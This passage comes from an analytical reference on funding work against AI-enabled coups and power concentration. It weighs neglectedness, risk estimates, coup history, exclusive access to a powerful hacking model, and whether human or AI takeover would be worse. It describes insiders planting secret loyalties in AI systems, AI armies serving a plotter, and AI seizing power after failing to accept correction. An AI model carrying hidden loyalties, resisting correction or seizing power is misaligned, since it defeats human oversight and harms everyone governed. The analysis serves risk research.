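| Democracy institutes, high estimate | $100M | 1/25 |
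| NATO countries' military spending | $1.2 trillion | 1/300,000 |

The last row would eliminate the case for working on the problem only if the other factors stay the same when the spending base rises from $4M to $1.2 trillion. If $400,000, a 10% increase on $4M, solves 0.1% of the problem, then at the same rate $120bn, a 10% increase on $1.2 trillion, would solve an impossible 30,000% of it. So either the specialists' money does almost nothing, or military spending typically does far less per dollar to solve this problem than specialist spending. The second seems much more likely.

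One remedy is to weight each kind of spending by how much it achieves per dollar compared with specialist work. With invented weights of a tenth for democracy institutes and a millionth for armies, $4M of specialist spending, $100M for democracy and $1.2 trillion for defence come to $4M + $10M + $1.2M, or $15.2M. An extra dollar is then worth about a quarter of what it would be if only the $4M counted. If the weight for armies were one in 100,000, the total would be $26M and an extra dollar would be worth about 15%. Nobody can choose between those two weights by intuition, so it is probably better to ask what armies would do.

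Whether military spending should count depends on the outcome. NATO's armies are an obvious defence against a foreign dictator who sets out to conquer the world. But if a head of state seizes power with AI soldiers, the military budget may have paid for them. Clare also noted that military spending can drive arms races. He thought hardly any of the institutions he mentioned were paying attention to the worst scenario, in which a technological breakthrough leads to a return of large-scale conquest and perhaps to permanent rule. Their budgets should therefore be discounted heavily, but not to zero, because a general who has never heard of the problem might still refuse to join a coup.

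Work on the power of technology companies is closer to the problem. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the AI Now Institute, among other grants, from an effort by foundations to shape AI for the public good. The Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* (2025) records another $367,500 to AI Now for research on concentrated power in the tech industry. Such research might help stop one company from growing too rich to restrain, but it would probably do little to stop one person from controlling an army of robots.

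Alignment research has more funding than work against AI-enabled coups, and some of it serves the same purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute says its Alignment Project has £27M for such research, including £5.6M from OpenAI. This funding could make the next grant on power concentration more or less valuable, depending on what the grant is for. If alignment researchers have already found a good way to detect hidden goals, paying someone else to develop one for secret loyalties adds little. But a rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders works only if researchers can make the systems obey it, so progress in alignment makes drafting the rule more valuable. The standard formula can't show this increase because it assumes that all existing effort reduces what the next dollar achieves.

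80,000 Hours thinks that better security at AI companies would concentrate power somewhat by slowing the spread of AI capabilities, but would also make it harder for insiders or spies to plant secret loyalties. On balance, it expects better security to reduce the risk. Security spending should therefore count as relevant, but at less than its full value.

### Counting neglectedness twice

A direct estimate of what a programme would achieve doesn't require any of these choices. For example, a researcher might study a $2M programme to audit AI systems for secret loyalties and conclude that it would cut a 5% risk of AI-enabled power concentration by 0.5% in relative terms. That is a reduction of 2.5 basis points, at $800,000 per basis point. Suppose a programme in another field is 100 times as large and costs $8M per basis point. If the outcomes the two programmes aim to prevent are equally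 bad, the audits are ten times as cost-effective.

The $800,000 figure already reflects how neglected the audits' field is. The audits were cheap for what they achieved because nobody had done them yet. A supporter who multiplied by another 100 because the field is 100 times more neglected, and claimed that the audits are 1,000 times as good, would be counting the same advantage twice.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. If the researcher already lowered her estimate because AI companies would probably have run similar audits two years later, critics would be wrong to lower it again because the companies spend a lot on security.

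Neglectedness is still a useful check on whether a direct estimate is believable. If thousands of people have worked on a problem for decades, a donor should doubt an estimate that one opportunity is ten times better than the rest, because someone would probably have taken it already. In a field of a few dozen people, it is quite possible that nobody has. Longview Philanthropy seems to consider neglectedness at roughly the right stage. It mentions neglectedness when explaining why it chose the problem, but judges individual proposals on their theory of change (how the work is supposed to lead to the result), track record, strategic judgement, risks and cost-effectiveness.

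### How much more could the field use?

Forethought said in its fundraiser that its work was limited by money, though a very neglected field may still have few good uses for a large sum. It was midway through a hiring round with strong applicants and expected to hire at least three researchers, but thought it might have to hire fewer than it should. It wanted $2.4M to cover its basic budget until June 2027, or $3.9M to expand as well. The extra $1.5M would pay for about three more people for eighteen months, plus events and fellowships. The added cost per person, around $324,000 a year, is close to the existing average, so Forethought didn't expect its researchers to become much more expensive as it grew.

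The claim that it could use more donations is plausible for a group of this size, which already has managers, a research agenda and applicants to choose from, although any organisation asking for donations has a reason to make that claim. It is weaker evidence that the field could grow tenfold in a year or two, as the Coefficient Giving grantmaker hoped. At Forethought's costs, employing 300 people would cost about $95M a year. They would also need supervisors, projects to work on, and good enough judgement not to make the problem worse.

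Longview seems to expect a shortage of people as well as money. Besides grants, it offers individuals career funding, typically for around three months, to learn the subject before they commit to a project. It hopes to attract people such as academics who need time off from teaching, former intelligence officers, investigative journalists and possible founders of new organisations. If most of them need months of preparation, doubling the funding this year will not double the amount of useful work done by the end of it.

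Donors may soon have much more to give. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112bn at the listing price, and cites an estimate that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37bn a year to intended giving. Many employees can't sell most of their shares until next spring, and nobody knows how much will go to which causes. Kumar Garg, who runs a non-profit that matches funders with scientific projects, also told WFTV that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". But 0.1% of $37bn would be $37M a year, about nine times the Future of Life Institute's programme.

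Much of the new money would come from people who own shares in AI companies, and one of the main fears about power concentration is that the head of an AI company might seize power. These shareholders may sincerely want to prevent that, but a field that depended on them might still find it easier to get funding for work on coups by politicians than on coups by company executives.

For a funder with $20M, the value of the first grant is therefore a poor guide to the value of the last. The first $2M might go to people who already have a good plan, and the next $5M to newcomers with promising ideas. The remaining $13M might pay for work that nobody would have proposed without the funding. Anyone estimating marginal value should state how much additional funding the estimate covers.

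### What early grants can teach

An exploratory grant can be worth making even if it removes almost none of the risk. Suppose a funder will have $20M to spend next year and can get one unit of good per $1M from a reliable alternative. She thinks there is a one in four chance that work on power concentration yields four units per $1M, and that otherwise it yields nothing. Both options average one unit per $1M, so she can expect 20 units from either.

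Now suppose that a $1M study this year would show whether the work is effective. If it is, she spends the $20M on it and gets 80 units. If it isn't, she spends the money on the alternative and gets 20. Her expected total rises to 35 units (a quarter of 80 plus three quarters of 20). The study is worth 15 units, while $1M spent directly on either option would have been worth one unit. Even if the study had only a 50% chance of being conclusive, it would be worth 7.5 units.

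The result depends heavily on the invented numbers, but it shows when a study is valuable. The study is worth nothing if the funder would spend the $20M the same way whatever it found. If she has only $2M left to spend, it is worth a tenth of the estimate. The study also has to come in time to be useful. Longview wants useful outputs in months rather than years, partly because it thinks important developments could happen soon.

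Funders seem to make some of these grants in order to learn. The Future of Life Institute wanted to find out who was in the field. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving both prefer to start with modest grants and renew or enlarge them after seeing results, which is a cheap way to find out what works. When Longview follows up on a grant, it also asks whether the grant has changed its views about that kind of work.

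There is also one example of research changing other people's priorities. Forethought says 80,000 Hours told it that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on the new problem ranking. If that ranking leads a few talented people into better careers, the research may have indirectly done a lot of good on a modest budget. But it would have done harm if it was wrong, because those people could have worked on something else.

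Longview Philanthropy requires for-profit grantees to publish what they produce unless there are legitimate security reasons not to. Such reasons will often apply in this field, since a study of which safeguards are easiest to defeat would also help someone plotting to seize power. Some of the most valuable findings may therefore reach only a few trusted readers, leaving other funders to pay for the same research again.

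## How likely is the outcome, and how far do the estimates differ?

Published estimates of the risk range from 0.003% to about 10%, so the highest is more than 3,000 times the lowest. The estimates are mostly for different events over different periods, and the actual disagreement is much smaller than this range suggests. Taken at face value, the range would affect cost-effectiveness far more than whether the field's budget is $4M or $15M.

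### Clare's three steps

Stephen Clare's calculation for 80,000 Hours covers roughly the next century and is the basis for the "below 1%" in his 2024 profile. He gives a 25% chance that new technologies, mainly AI, will make it technically possible for a ruler to entrench himself, a 25% chance that some leader or group will try, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives 0.3%, or about 1 in 330.

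Clare is unsure about all three inputs and invites readers to substitute their own. Halving all three gives 0.04% and doubling them gives 2.5%, so two people whose inputs are each within a factor of two of Clare's can get answers that differ by a factor of 64. Setting every input to 50% gives 12.5%.

Changing the last step could raise the total the most. Making either of the first two steps certain would only quadruple the total, to 1.25%, while raising the last step from 5% to 50% would multiply it by ten, to about 3%. The last step has two parts, because the ruler has to gain a decisive advantage over his rivals and then entrench his rule. A reader who gives him an even chance of each would put the last step at 25% and the total at 1.6%, without assuming anything that sounds extreme.

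The 5% estimate already includes the effect of resistance by the rest of the world, which could explain much of the low total. If, for illustration, the chance of success were 20% without resistance, the total would be 1.25%, so resistance would be reducing the risk by almost a full percentage point.

One early reader doubted that most countries would resist. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to do now. If the reader is right, the probability of the last step should be higher than 5%. But allies of a state that is about to become unbeatable have as much to fear from it as its enemies do, so the alliance might break up when it mattered.

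Clare also thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a regime entrenching itself in one very powerful country. His last step seems to leave out many of those cases, since a regime could hold its own territory indefinitely without a decisive advantage over its rivals. An estimate that counts permanent tyranny over a fifth of humanity as part of the problem should therefore be higher than 0.3%.

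### The figure of 1 in 30,000

An earlier version of Clare's calculation gave a much lower figure, 1 in 30,000. This looks like a misplaced decimal point, because 0.3% written as a fraction is 0.003, and 0.003% is roughly 1 in 30,000. But the two versions started from different inputs:

| Step | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10%: someone invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge | 25%: technology makes entrenchment possible |
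| Second | 3%: a totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to do so becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to entrench their rule |
| Third | 1%: that state uses it to entrench its rule perpetually | 5%: they gain a decisive advantage and entrench their rule |
| Result | 0.003%, about 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, about 1 in 330 |

The result rose about a hundredfold, although no input rose more than about eightfold. The second input rose most, and its meaning also changed. The earlier version required a totalitarian state, while the later one requires only somebody who wants to stay in power. The later version seems better on this point. One reader had asked what could justify the 1%, and whether a totalitarian regime might start out as a democracy or even a company. 80,000 Hours says it updated the article in response to feedback but doesn't list the changes, so it isn't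 clear whether these objections were the reason.

Both calculations include the figure 0.3%, so they are easy to confuse. In the earlier one, it is the chance that a totalitarian regime gains unprecedented power (10% times 3%), whether or not the regime lasts.

80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%". That phrase fits 1 in 330 and 1 in 30,000 equally well, yet a donor might be right to act on the first probability and ignore the second. This is a good reason to prefer numbers to phrases, even when the numbers are guesses.

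### Estimates of other events

Caplan's 5% for a lasting world totalitarian government is 16 times Clare's figure, but it covers the next thousand years rather than a century. If the risk were the same in every century, 5% over a thousand years would be about 0.5% per century, which is close to Clare's 0.3%. That assumption is crude, because people who worry mainly about AI will expect more of the risk to come early. Still, the two estimates may be closer than the raw percentages suggest.

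Caplan also put the probability at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. If these were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. Someone who gave a world state only a 2% chance but otherwise agreed with Caplan would arrive at 0.6%. The 5% therefore depends heavily on his forecast of political unification and little on AI.

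Caplan's other two conditions both involve cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality. He puts the probability at 3% if parents remain free to use it as they like, and at 10% if governments regulate it extensively. Only control over the technology differs between the two cases, which is a reason to be careful with forecasts that infer a technology's danger only from what it can do.

The reader who doubted the resistance also estimated a chance of perhaps more than 1% that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a non-trivial part of humanity's future, but agreed that control of all or most of it was very unlikely. Autocracies produce about 20% to 25% of the world's output, and a naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future. That assumes none of them reforms, which is a strong assumption over centuries. Still, the reader's event is so much broader than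 Clare's that a figure several times higher doesn't contradict his.

Tom Davidson's estimate is the highest of the group, and it concerns only the United States. He gave it in the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), and The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* has the transcript. Asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, Davidson guessed "10% or something". He would have said around 2% if he ignored AI and looked only at existing political trends, so AI accounts for about eight of the ten percentage points.

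Davidson's reasons were that he expected AI to improve quickly, that the US government had no interest in regulating AI companies, and that it was doing a poor job of constraining the president. He declined to give a number for the next five years. A constant yearly risk would imply about 1.7%, but he doesn't think the risk is constant. He said he sees a risk within five years only because AI might automate AI research. He also expects the danger to pass eventually, because AI systems that protect the balance of power could make a country much harder to take over than any democracy is today.

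A much larger estimate, from the computer scientist David Duvenaud, sometimes comes up in the same conversations. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Duvenaud gives a 70% to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. He is talking about gradual disempowerment, which he thinks could happen even if AI systems do what their operators want. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a small group to take power, so his figure can't be used as an estimate of the risk of AI-enabled power concentration.

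| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, later version | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches their rule | About a century | 0.3% |
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 5% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of countries doesn't fall | 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| Caplan | The same, if only one country is left | 1,000 years | 25% |
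| A reader of Clare's article | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a non-trivial part of the future | Open-ended | Perhaps more than 1% |
| Davidson | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years from 2025 | About 10% |
| Davidson | A coup in the United States, on political trends without AI | 30 years from 2025 | About 2% |
| Duvenaud | Destruction of much of what humanity values | By 2100 | 70–80% |

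Averaging Clare's 0.3%, Caplan's 5% and Davidson's 10% would be a mistake, because they cover different events over different periods. The mean, about 5%, is not the probability of any particular event. For example, a coup in Washington might be over within a year, while a world government could turn totalitarian in 2900 without a coup.

A better use of the estimates is to check whether they can all be true. If Davidson's 10% and Clare's 0.3% are both right, at most about 3% of AI-enabled coups in the United States can lead to the entrenched rule Clare had in mind. That is possible, but Davidson would probably find it too low, because he thinks a coup there may be the best first step towards ruling the world.

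His argument to 80,000 Hours was partly economic. The British Empire's share of world output grew from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, partly because Britain industrialised first. The United States already has about 25%. If its economy grew as much relative to everyone else's as Britain's did, it would end up with roughly three quarters of world output. Britain's growth took four centuries, so the comparison works only if AI makes the process far faster and other countries can't copy the technology in the meantime. Someone who thinks they could copy it will find the 3% easier to accept.

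### How multiplying steps can mislead

Clare's method splits an event into steps and multiplies their probabilities, so people can see where they disagree. Its main weakness is that the steps usually depend on each other. Whoever estimates the second step should assume the first has already happened, which is hard to do consistently.

The same problem appears when someone is torn between two pictures of the future. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the world is fragile or robust. In the fragile world, AI is extremely powerful and institutions are weak, so she would put the three steps at 45%, 45% and 9%. In the robust world she would put them at 5%, 5% and 1%. Her averages are 25%, 25% and 5%, exactly Clare's inputs, and multiplying them gives 0.3%. But the fragile world has a 1.8% risk and the robust world has almost none, so her real estimate should be 0.9%, three times as high.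 (These numbers are invented, and the correction would be larger for a longer chain.)

Extra steps can also lower an estimate without anyone noticing, and a critic who wants a low estimate can nearly always find another step to add. For example, someone might add a fourth step to Clare's chain, a 50% chance that nobody overthrows the ruler in his first decade. This halves the total, even though the 5% for successful entrenchment already accounted for a possible overthrow.

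Leaving out routes has the same effect. Clare describes four ways stable totalitarianism might arise: a totalitarian government comes to dominate the world, international institutions drift towards totalitarianism, someone uses AI to bring down a democracy, or a regime entrenches itself in one large country. A single chain of three steps is supposed to cover all four, which works only if each input is a total across every route. A reader who pictures a dictator conquering the world is likely to enter lower numbers.

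### What past coups suggest

Estimates can instead start from how often similar events have happened. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the 20th century, mostly outside mature democracies. That is about four a year. Across 150 countries, a round number chosen for illustration, this gives each country a 2.7% chance of a coup per year, or 56% over 30 years.

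That figure is a poor guide for the United States, which has never had a successful military coup. For events that have never happened, statisticians sometimes use Laplace's rule of succession. If something hasn't occurred in *n* years, the rule gives a chance of *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1) that it will occur at least once in the next *m* years. The US constitution took effect 237 years ago, in 1789, so the rule gives a 30 ÷ 268, or 11%, chance of a coup in the next 30 years. If we instead pool 20 stable democracies that have each gone 75 years without a coup, *n* is 1,500 and the rule gives 2%.

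The estimated probability is 56%, 11% or 2%, depending on which countries and years one counts as similar, and none of these calculations includes AI. The 2% figure matches Davidson's estimate without AI, but this is weak confirmation, because a slightly different set of countries and years would have given a different number.

Data on military coups alone would also miss executive coups, which may be the more relevant danger for rich democracies. On AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguished the two, describing an executive coup as one in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well and executive coups less well. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power, and Hungary looked like a promising one before Viktor Orbán did. Such cases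 are hard to count because it is rarely obvious when the last check disappeared.

AI might remove the reason coups in democracies are rare. Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight on the losing side, so plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest can't tell what everyone else thinks. In the United States, soldiers strongly expect each other to obey the constitution, so a plotter can hardly suggest a coup to them.

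Robots needn't have any such expectation. If the army consists of machines that obey the head of state, the long record of loyal soldiers is no longer evidence of what the army will do. Davidson points out that the plotter might not need most of the machines. If 10% were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% had instructions to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could act and nobody would stop them.

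Ordinary citizens would lose bargaining power too. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. A ruler with AI systems that could do everyone's job would have less need for public support. But this holds only once AI can replace people completely. While AI just helps soldiers and officials work faster, the ruler still depends on them, and the historical record remains a fairly good guide. A forecaster who relies on past coups is therefore assuming that AI won't completely replace people in the period the forecast covers.

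History can also make the danger look too large. Most of those 200 coups toppled governments that weren't robust democracies, and none led to anything like permanent rule over the world. Counting them may help with Davidson's question about a coup in one country, but not with the last step of Clare's calculation, because that step has no past successes to count.

### How far ahead one developer gets

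Several inputs depend on whether one AI developer pulls far ahead of the others. Forethought considers the risk of AI-enabled coups significant, especially if one project has much more powerful AI than its competitors or if armies deploy fully autonomous systems.

An insider is more likely to be in a position to seize power when one company is far ahead of the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an insider plants a secret loyalty in any given company's systems. If one company is far ahead, its insider faces no comparable rival, so the chance that someone is in a position to seize power is 10%. If two companies are level and neither insider could succeed against the other company's systems, both companies would have to be compromised and the two insiders would have to cooperate. The chance of that is at most 1% if the two compromises are independent.

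It is reasonable to assume that secret loyalties arise independently at different companies. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that one company's systems being secretly loyal to an insider doesn't make it particularly likely that another's are. Accidental misalignment is different, because companies that train their systems in similar ways may well make the same mistakes. Competition between developers should therefore reduce the risk of human takeover more than the risk of AI takeover. This is a reason not to use an estimate for AI takeover as an estimate for human takeover, even though the two could happen in similar ways.

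Davidson expects pressure towards a single leader. Training a frontier system costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little, which favours a monopoly. Governments might also merge projects for security. And the first company to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. To use invented figures, if its nearest rival is three months behind and automation makes progress ten times faster, the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old pace before the rival automates too. A small gap between companies today is therefore only mildly reassuring.

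The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a LessWrong post from May, says there is no credible reason to think that other leading companies will remain far behind, and predicts that open models will eventually have similar abilities. If that is right, no single company will keep this advantage for long. But a lead of a few months could still matter if it came when AI started to automate research.

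When asked what might predict a coup, Davidson first suggested watching the gap between the top companies, and then the gap between them and open models. He would also watch how much of the army and the government is run by AI systems, and whether Congress or the courts can see how companies and officials use the most dangerous capabilities. An estimate tied to measurements like these could change every few months. Most of the figures in the table are one-off guesses, and some are old, such as Caplan's from 2008.

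### Exclusive access after Claude Mythos

Before 2026, exclusive access to the strongest systems was mostly a prediction. Anthropic then limited Mythos to its own staff and a few outside customers. It later gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and discover and exploit vulnerabilities on its own.

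*The coup that arrived early*, another LessWrong post, argues that these events vindicate Forethought's 2025 report, whose scenarios it says had "started looking like a description of the present". That goes too far. Mythos best fits the scenario in which plotters hack an army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and taking control of others. This scenario requires an army that relies on such weapons and somebody who wants to attack it. Mythos makes the hacking more plausible but is little evidence about the other two conditions.

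The May post is more careful. It argues that Mythos makes some kinds of coup more plausible because causing serious disruption at a critical moment would take fewer people. It describes Anthropic's behavior as responsible but objects that a private company decided by its own criteria whose infrastructure deserved protection. It gives no probabilities.

A commenter on the post extended the argument by comparing Mythos to the radio station in Libya's 1969 coup. The commenter argued that as long as Mythos remains unique, everyone who wants to gain or keep power has a reason to control it. On this view, either somebody in power takes it over, Anthropic uses it to seek power, or it stops being unique because Anthropic releases it or a rival catches up. The comparison is helpful for understanding the incentives but less so for the mechanism. A radio station helps plotters by changing what soldiers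 expect each other to do, which a tool for breaking into computers can do only if the plotters use it to take over what soldiers see and hear.

The commenter thinks the danger from Mythos grows for as long as Anthropic keeps the model to itself, while the May post predicts that small groups of plotters will find it easier to act when the capability spreads. Both can be true, because restricting the model makes it easier for insiders to seize power and harder for outsiders, and releasing it does the opposite. Someone using Mythos to revise a risk estimate therefore has to decide which group is the bigger threat. In a country like the United States, insiders seem more worrying because they also have money, political connections and advance knowledge of what the next model can do. In a poor country with weak computer security and an army that civilians barely control, outsiders may be the bigger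 threat.

How much the news should change an estimate depends on how likely the event seemed beforehand. Suppose someone accepted Davidson's 10%, believed that half of that risk depended on a company holding back its strongest model, and thought there was a 50% chance of that happening. Now that a company has done so, that half of the risk doubles from 5% to 10%, and the total rises to 15%. If they had thought the chance was 90%, the total would rise only to 10.6%.

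The smaller change seems closer to right. A company that builds a model this good at breaking into computers has an obvious reason to hold it back, whether or not anyone wants to seize power, and Anthropic did give other large companies access. The coup scenarios also assume much more than a model being held back from the public. In them, a handful of people have the strongest systems and their opponents have nothing close.

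Release dates are a poor measure of exclusive access because a company's staff can use a model before anyone outside does. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that, as he understood it, it was not too hard for people inside the leading companies to get a version that has no safeguards and follows any instruction. He thinks that once AI systems match the best human experts, a leader who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million people working out how to seize control. Meanwhile, the public might be using a slightly older model and notice nothing unusual.

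## How bad would it be, and could it be better than the alternative?

Estimates usually represent severity as the share of the future's value that the outcome would destroy. A severity of 1 means that nothing of value remains, and a severity of 0.1 means that the future is 90% as good as it would otherwise have been. If the chance of AI-enabled power concentration is 5%, the expected loss is 0.5% of the future's value at a severity of 0.1 and 2.5% at a severity of 0.5. Two people who disagree only about severity could therefore differ by a factor of five in how much they value the same grant.

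The loss can also be greater than 1, because a ruler could create a future worse than an empty one. In an invented example, there is a 60% chance of a decent ruler who loses 20% of the future's value, a 35% chance of a selfish one who loses 70%, and a 5% chance of a sadist who loses 300% (all the value of a good future, plus suffering twice as bad as that future would have been good). The average loss is about 0.5, and the 5% chance of a sadist accounts for almost a third of it.

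### Who rules, and who has a say

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives two reasons to expect tyranny. People willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and even well-meaning rulers have little reason to keep their promises once nobody can remove them. She cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a power grab selects for psychopaths, narcissists and sadists, so the ruler would probably be worse than a randomly chosen person. He also thinks a randomly chosen ruler would be worse than shared power, partly because people who have to agree tend to settle on fairer rules than they would choose alone. Shared power also lets people trade. If one person cares only about the Earth's environment and another only about what happens to distant stars, both can get nearly everything they want. If either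 rules alone, the other may get nothing, even if the ruler isn't cruel.

Hadshar lists three reasons to expect a milder outcome, though she doesn't find them particularly compelling: AI might make everyone rich, a completely secure ruler would have less need to repress anyone, and the person who ends up in charge might be unusually competent or have taken power reluctantly to stop a reckless race.

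The first argument, about wealth, is weaker than it looks because severity depends on what would have happened otherwise. If AI would make people rich under a democracy too, their wealth under a dictator doesn't reduce the loss. The argument about repression is better, since much of autocrats' repression is meant to keep them in power. But it applies only once the ruler feels secure, and it doesn't cover repression driven by spite or fanaticism. A reluctant ruler is easier to imagine leading an emergency government project than plotting to plant secret loyalties.

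Even a rich and peaceful society could lose something important. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined elections in which the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes. Most people are getting richer, so they don't object. Someone who counts only well-being might put the loss close to zero, but someone who thinks political voice is in itself worth a tenth of a good future would put it at 0.1 or more, however kind the oligarchs were.

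Hadshar also worries that a narrow group would impose its current moral views without questioning them, as if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. This matters even to people who see no value in voting for its own sake. A kind ruler may be wrong about what makes a good future, and if power were concentrated, fewer people would be able to discover the mistake. The ruler could ask an AI system for moral advice, but might not want to.

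### How long the rule would last

Hadshar argues that AI could let a dictator's goals outlive him, and that it could make strikes and uprisings ineffective because machines would do the work and the fighting. If the regime ruled the whole world, it would also have no foreign enemies.

"AGI and Lock-in" (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case for very long persistence. It argues that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a complicated set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Human institutions drift because each generation reinterprets what the last one wanted. A digital system can store many copies of the original goals in different places, use error correction to repair any that change, and consult them when a new situation arises.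 If AI systems also do the policing, there may be no human successors who could rebel.

This argument is about what a ruler could do, and many might not want to do it. A ruler might leave room for his own views to change, or hand over power when he grows old. But for anyone who cares about the very long run, even a modest chance of permanence accounts for most of the expected loss. Suppose the future could last a million years and a bad regime makes the world half as good for as long as it lasts. A regime that falls after a thousand years destroys 0.05% of the future's value, while one that never falls destroys 50%. If there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent and a 90% chance that it falls after a thousand years, about 99% of the expected loss comes from the permanent case.

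Short regimes can still do permanent damage. Hadshar notes that whoever first claims resources in space might be able to hold them indefinitely, if such claims turn out to be defensible. A dictatorship that lasted only 20 years could then decide who owned most of the solar system for much longer. (A ruler who killed everyone outside his own country would also leave something that no later revolution could undo.)

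Davidson told AXRP that he ranks AI-enabled coups above AI-enabled bioterrorism partly because he can easily imagine someone seizing power and keeping it. He also argued that killing everyone with a pathogen is hard, that very few people want to, and that AI would help with the defences too. He said he hadn't thought about the comparison in depth.

### If only people alive now count

None of this matters much to someone who cares only about people alive today. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might still give such a person good reason to work on the largest risks from AI.

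To see how that could work here, take the invented programme from the start of this reference, which spends $100M to reduce a 5% risk by 1% in relative terms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in one case in ten the regime kills a quarter of the world's 8 billion people, who would each have lived another 40 years. In the other nine, everyone loses the equivalent of 5% of their quality of life for 30 years.

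| | Life-years lost if it happens | Weighted by how often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killing (1 case in 10) | 80bn | 8bn |
| Ordinary oppression (9 cases in 10) | 12bn | 10.8bn |
| Total | – | 18.8bn |

A 5% risk of losing 18.8 billion life-years is an expected loss of 940 million. The programme would prevent 1% of that loss, or 9.4 million life-years, at about $11 each. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000 and each life saved adds 50 years, it spends $100 per life-year, which would make the programme about nine times as cost-effective. But if the risk were 0.5%, or if the programme achieved a tenth as much, the two would be about equally cost-effective. A reader who ignores future generations can therefore think that working on the problem is a good use of money, but not an overwhelmingly good one.

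Power concentration's rank among other catastrophes would change more. Extinction would take 320 billion life-years from the same 8 billion people, so on these numbers power concentration is about 6% as bad. If the two were equally likely and tractable, work on power concentration would have to be about 17 times more neglected to be as cost-effective as work against extinction. For someone who thinks lasting rule by a small group would destroy half the value of the long-run future, it would have to be only twice as neglected.

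Counting everyone who lives during the next century makes little difference to this comparison. With 10 billion people alive at any time, the loss from a full century of oppression is 50 billion life-years, about four times as much as before, but the loss from extinction also triples, to a trillion.

The shorter horizon has more effect on which projects look best. For someone alive now, a dictatorship that lasts 60 years is nearly as bad as one that lasts forever, so preventing the seizure of power is worth a lot, while keeping the resulting regime from lasting millennia is worth almost nothing. Priorities also depend on whether a misaligned AI would kill people. If it would rule them instead, as some expect, human takeover and AI takeover could be much closer in how bad they are.

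### Would an AI takeover be worse?

People who thought about superhuman AI traditionally assumed that an AI takeover would be much worse than a human one. They expected an AI that seized power to have alien values and do nothing worthwhile with the universe, probably after killing everyone, whereas they thought a selfish human would eventually run out of selfish uses for it. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

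Davidson bases his argument on how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish and cruel whenever that was to their advantage, and society can't read people's thoughts or watch them all the time. AI developers choose what to train their systems on, can monitor them far more closely, and put a lot of effort into rewarding them for being kind. As of early 2025, Davidson thought AI systems were already nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He acknowledged that it might be hard to keep rewarding only good behaviour once the systems became superhuman, because developers could unknowingly reward tricks.

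But the relevant comparison is between an AI that would actually seize power and a human who would. Davidson explains how this could reverse the result, so that AI systems have better values on average but make worse rulers. In an invented example where values are scored out of 100, humans average 50 and AI systems average 70, but the AI scores vary four times as much (a standard deviation of 40 rather than 10) because nobody knows how their training will turn out. If the scores follow bell curves, can fall below zero, and only those who score below 30 try to seize power, the humans who try average about 26 and the AI systems about 9.

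Davidson then points out that even an AI with excellent goals might seize power if training had failed to make it respect the law and accept correction. In the invented example, if willingness to seize power were unrelated to the quality of an AI's values, the AI rulers would still average 70. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, since a developer who failed to teach an AI to accept correction has probably also done worse at teaching it good values.

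Selection is also a problem with human rulers, some of whom would be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals might waste the universe's resources, but it would have no particular reason to torture anyone. Davidson also thinks it very important that an AI capable of taking over would probably be too competent to mishandle threats or dangerous new technologies. That advantage seems less certain, because a human ruler would also have advanced AI and could follow its advice.

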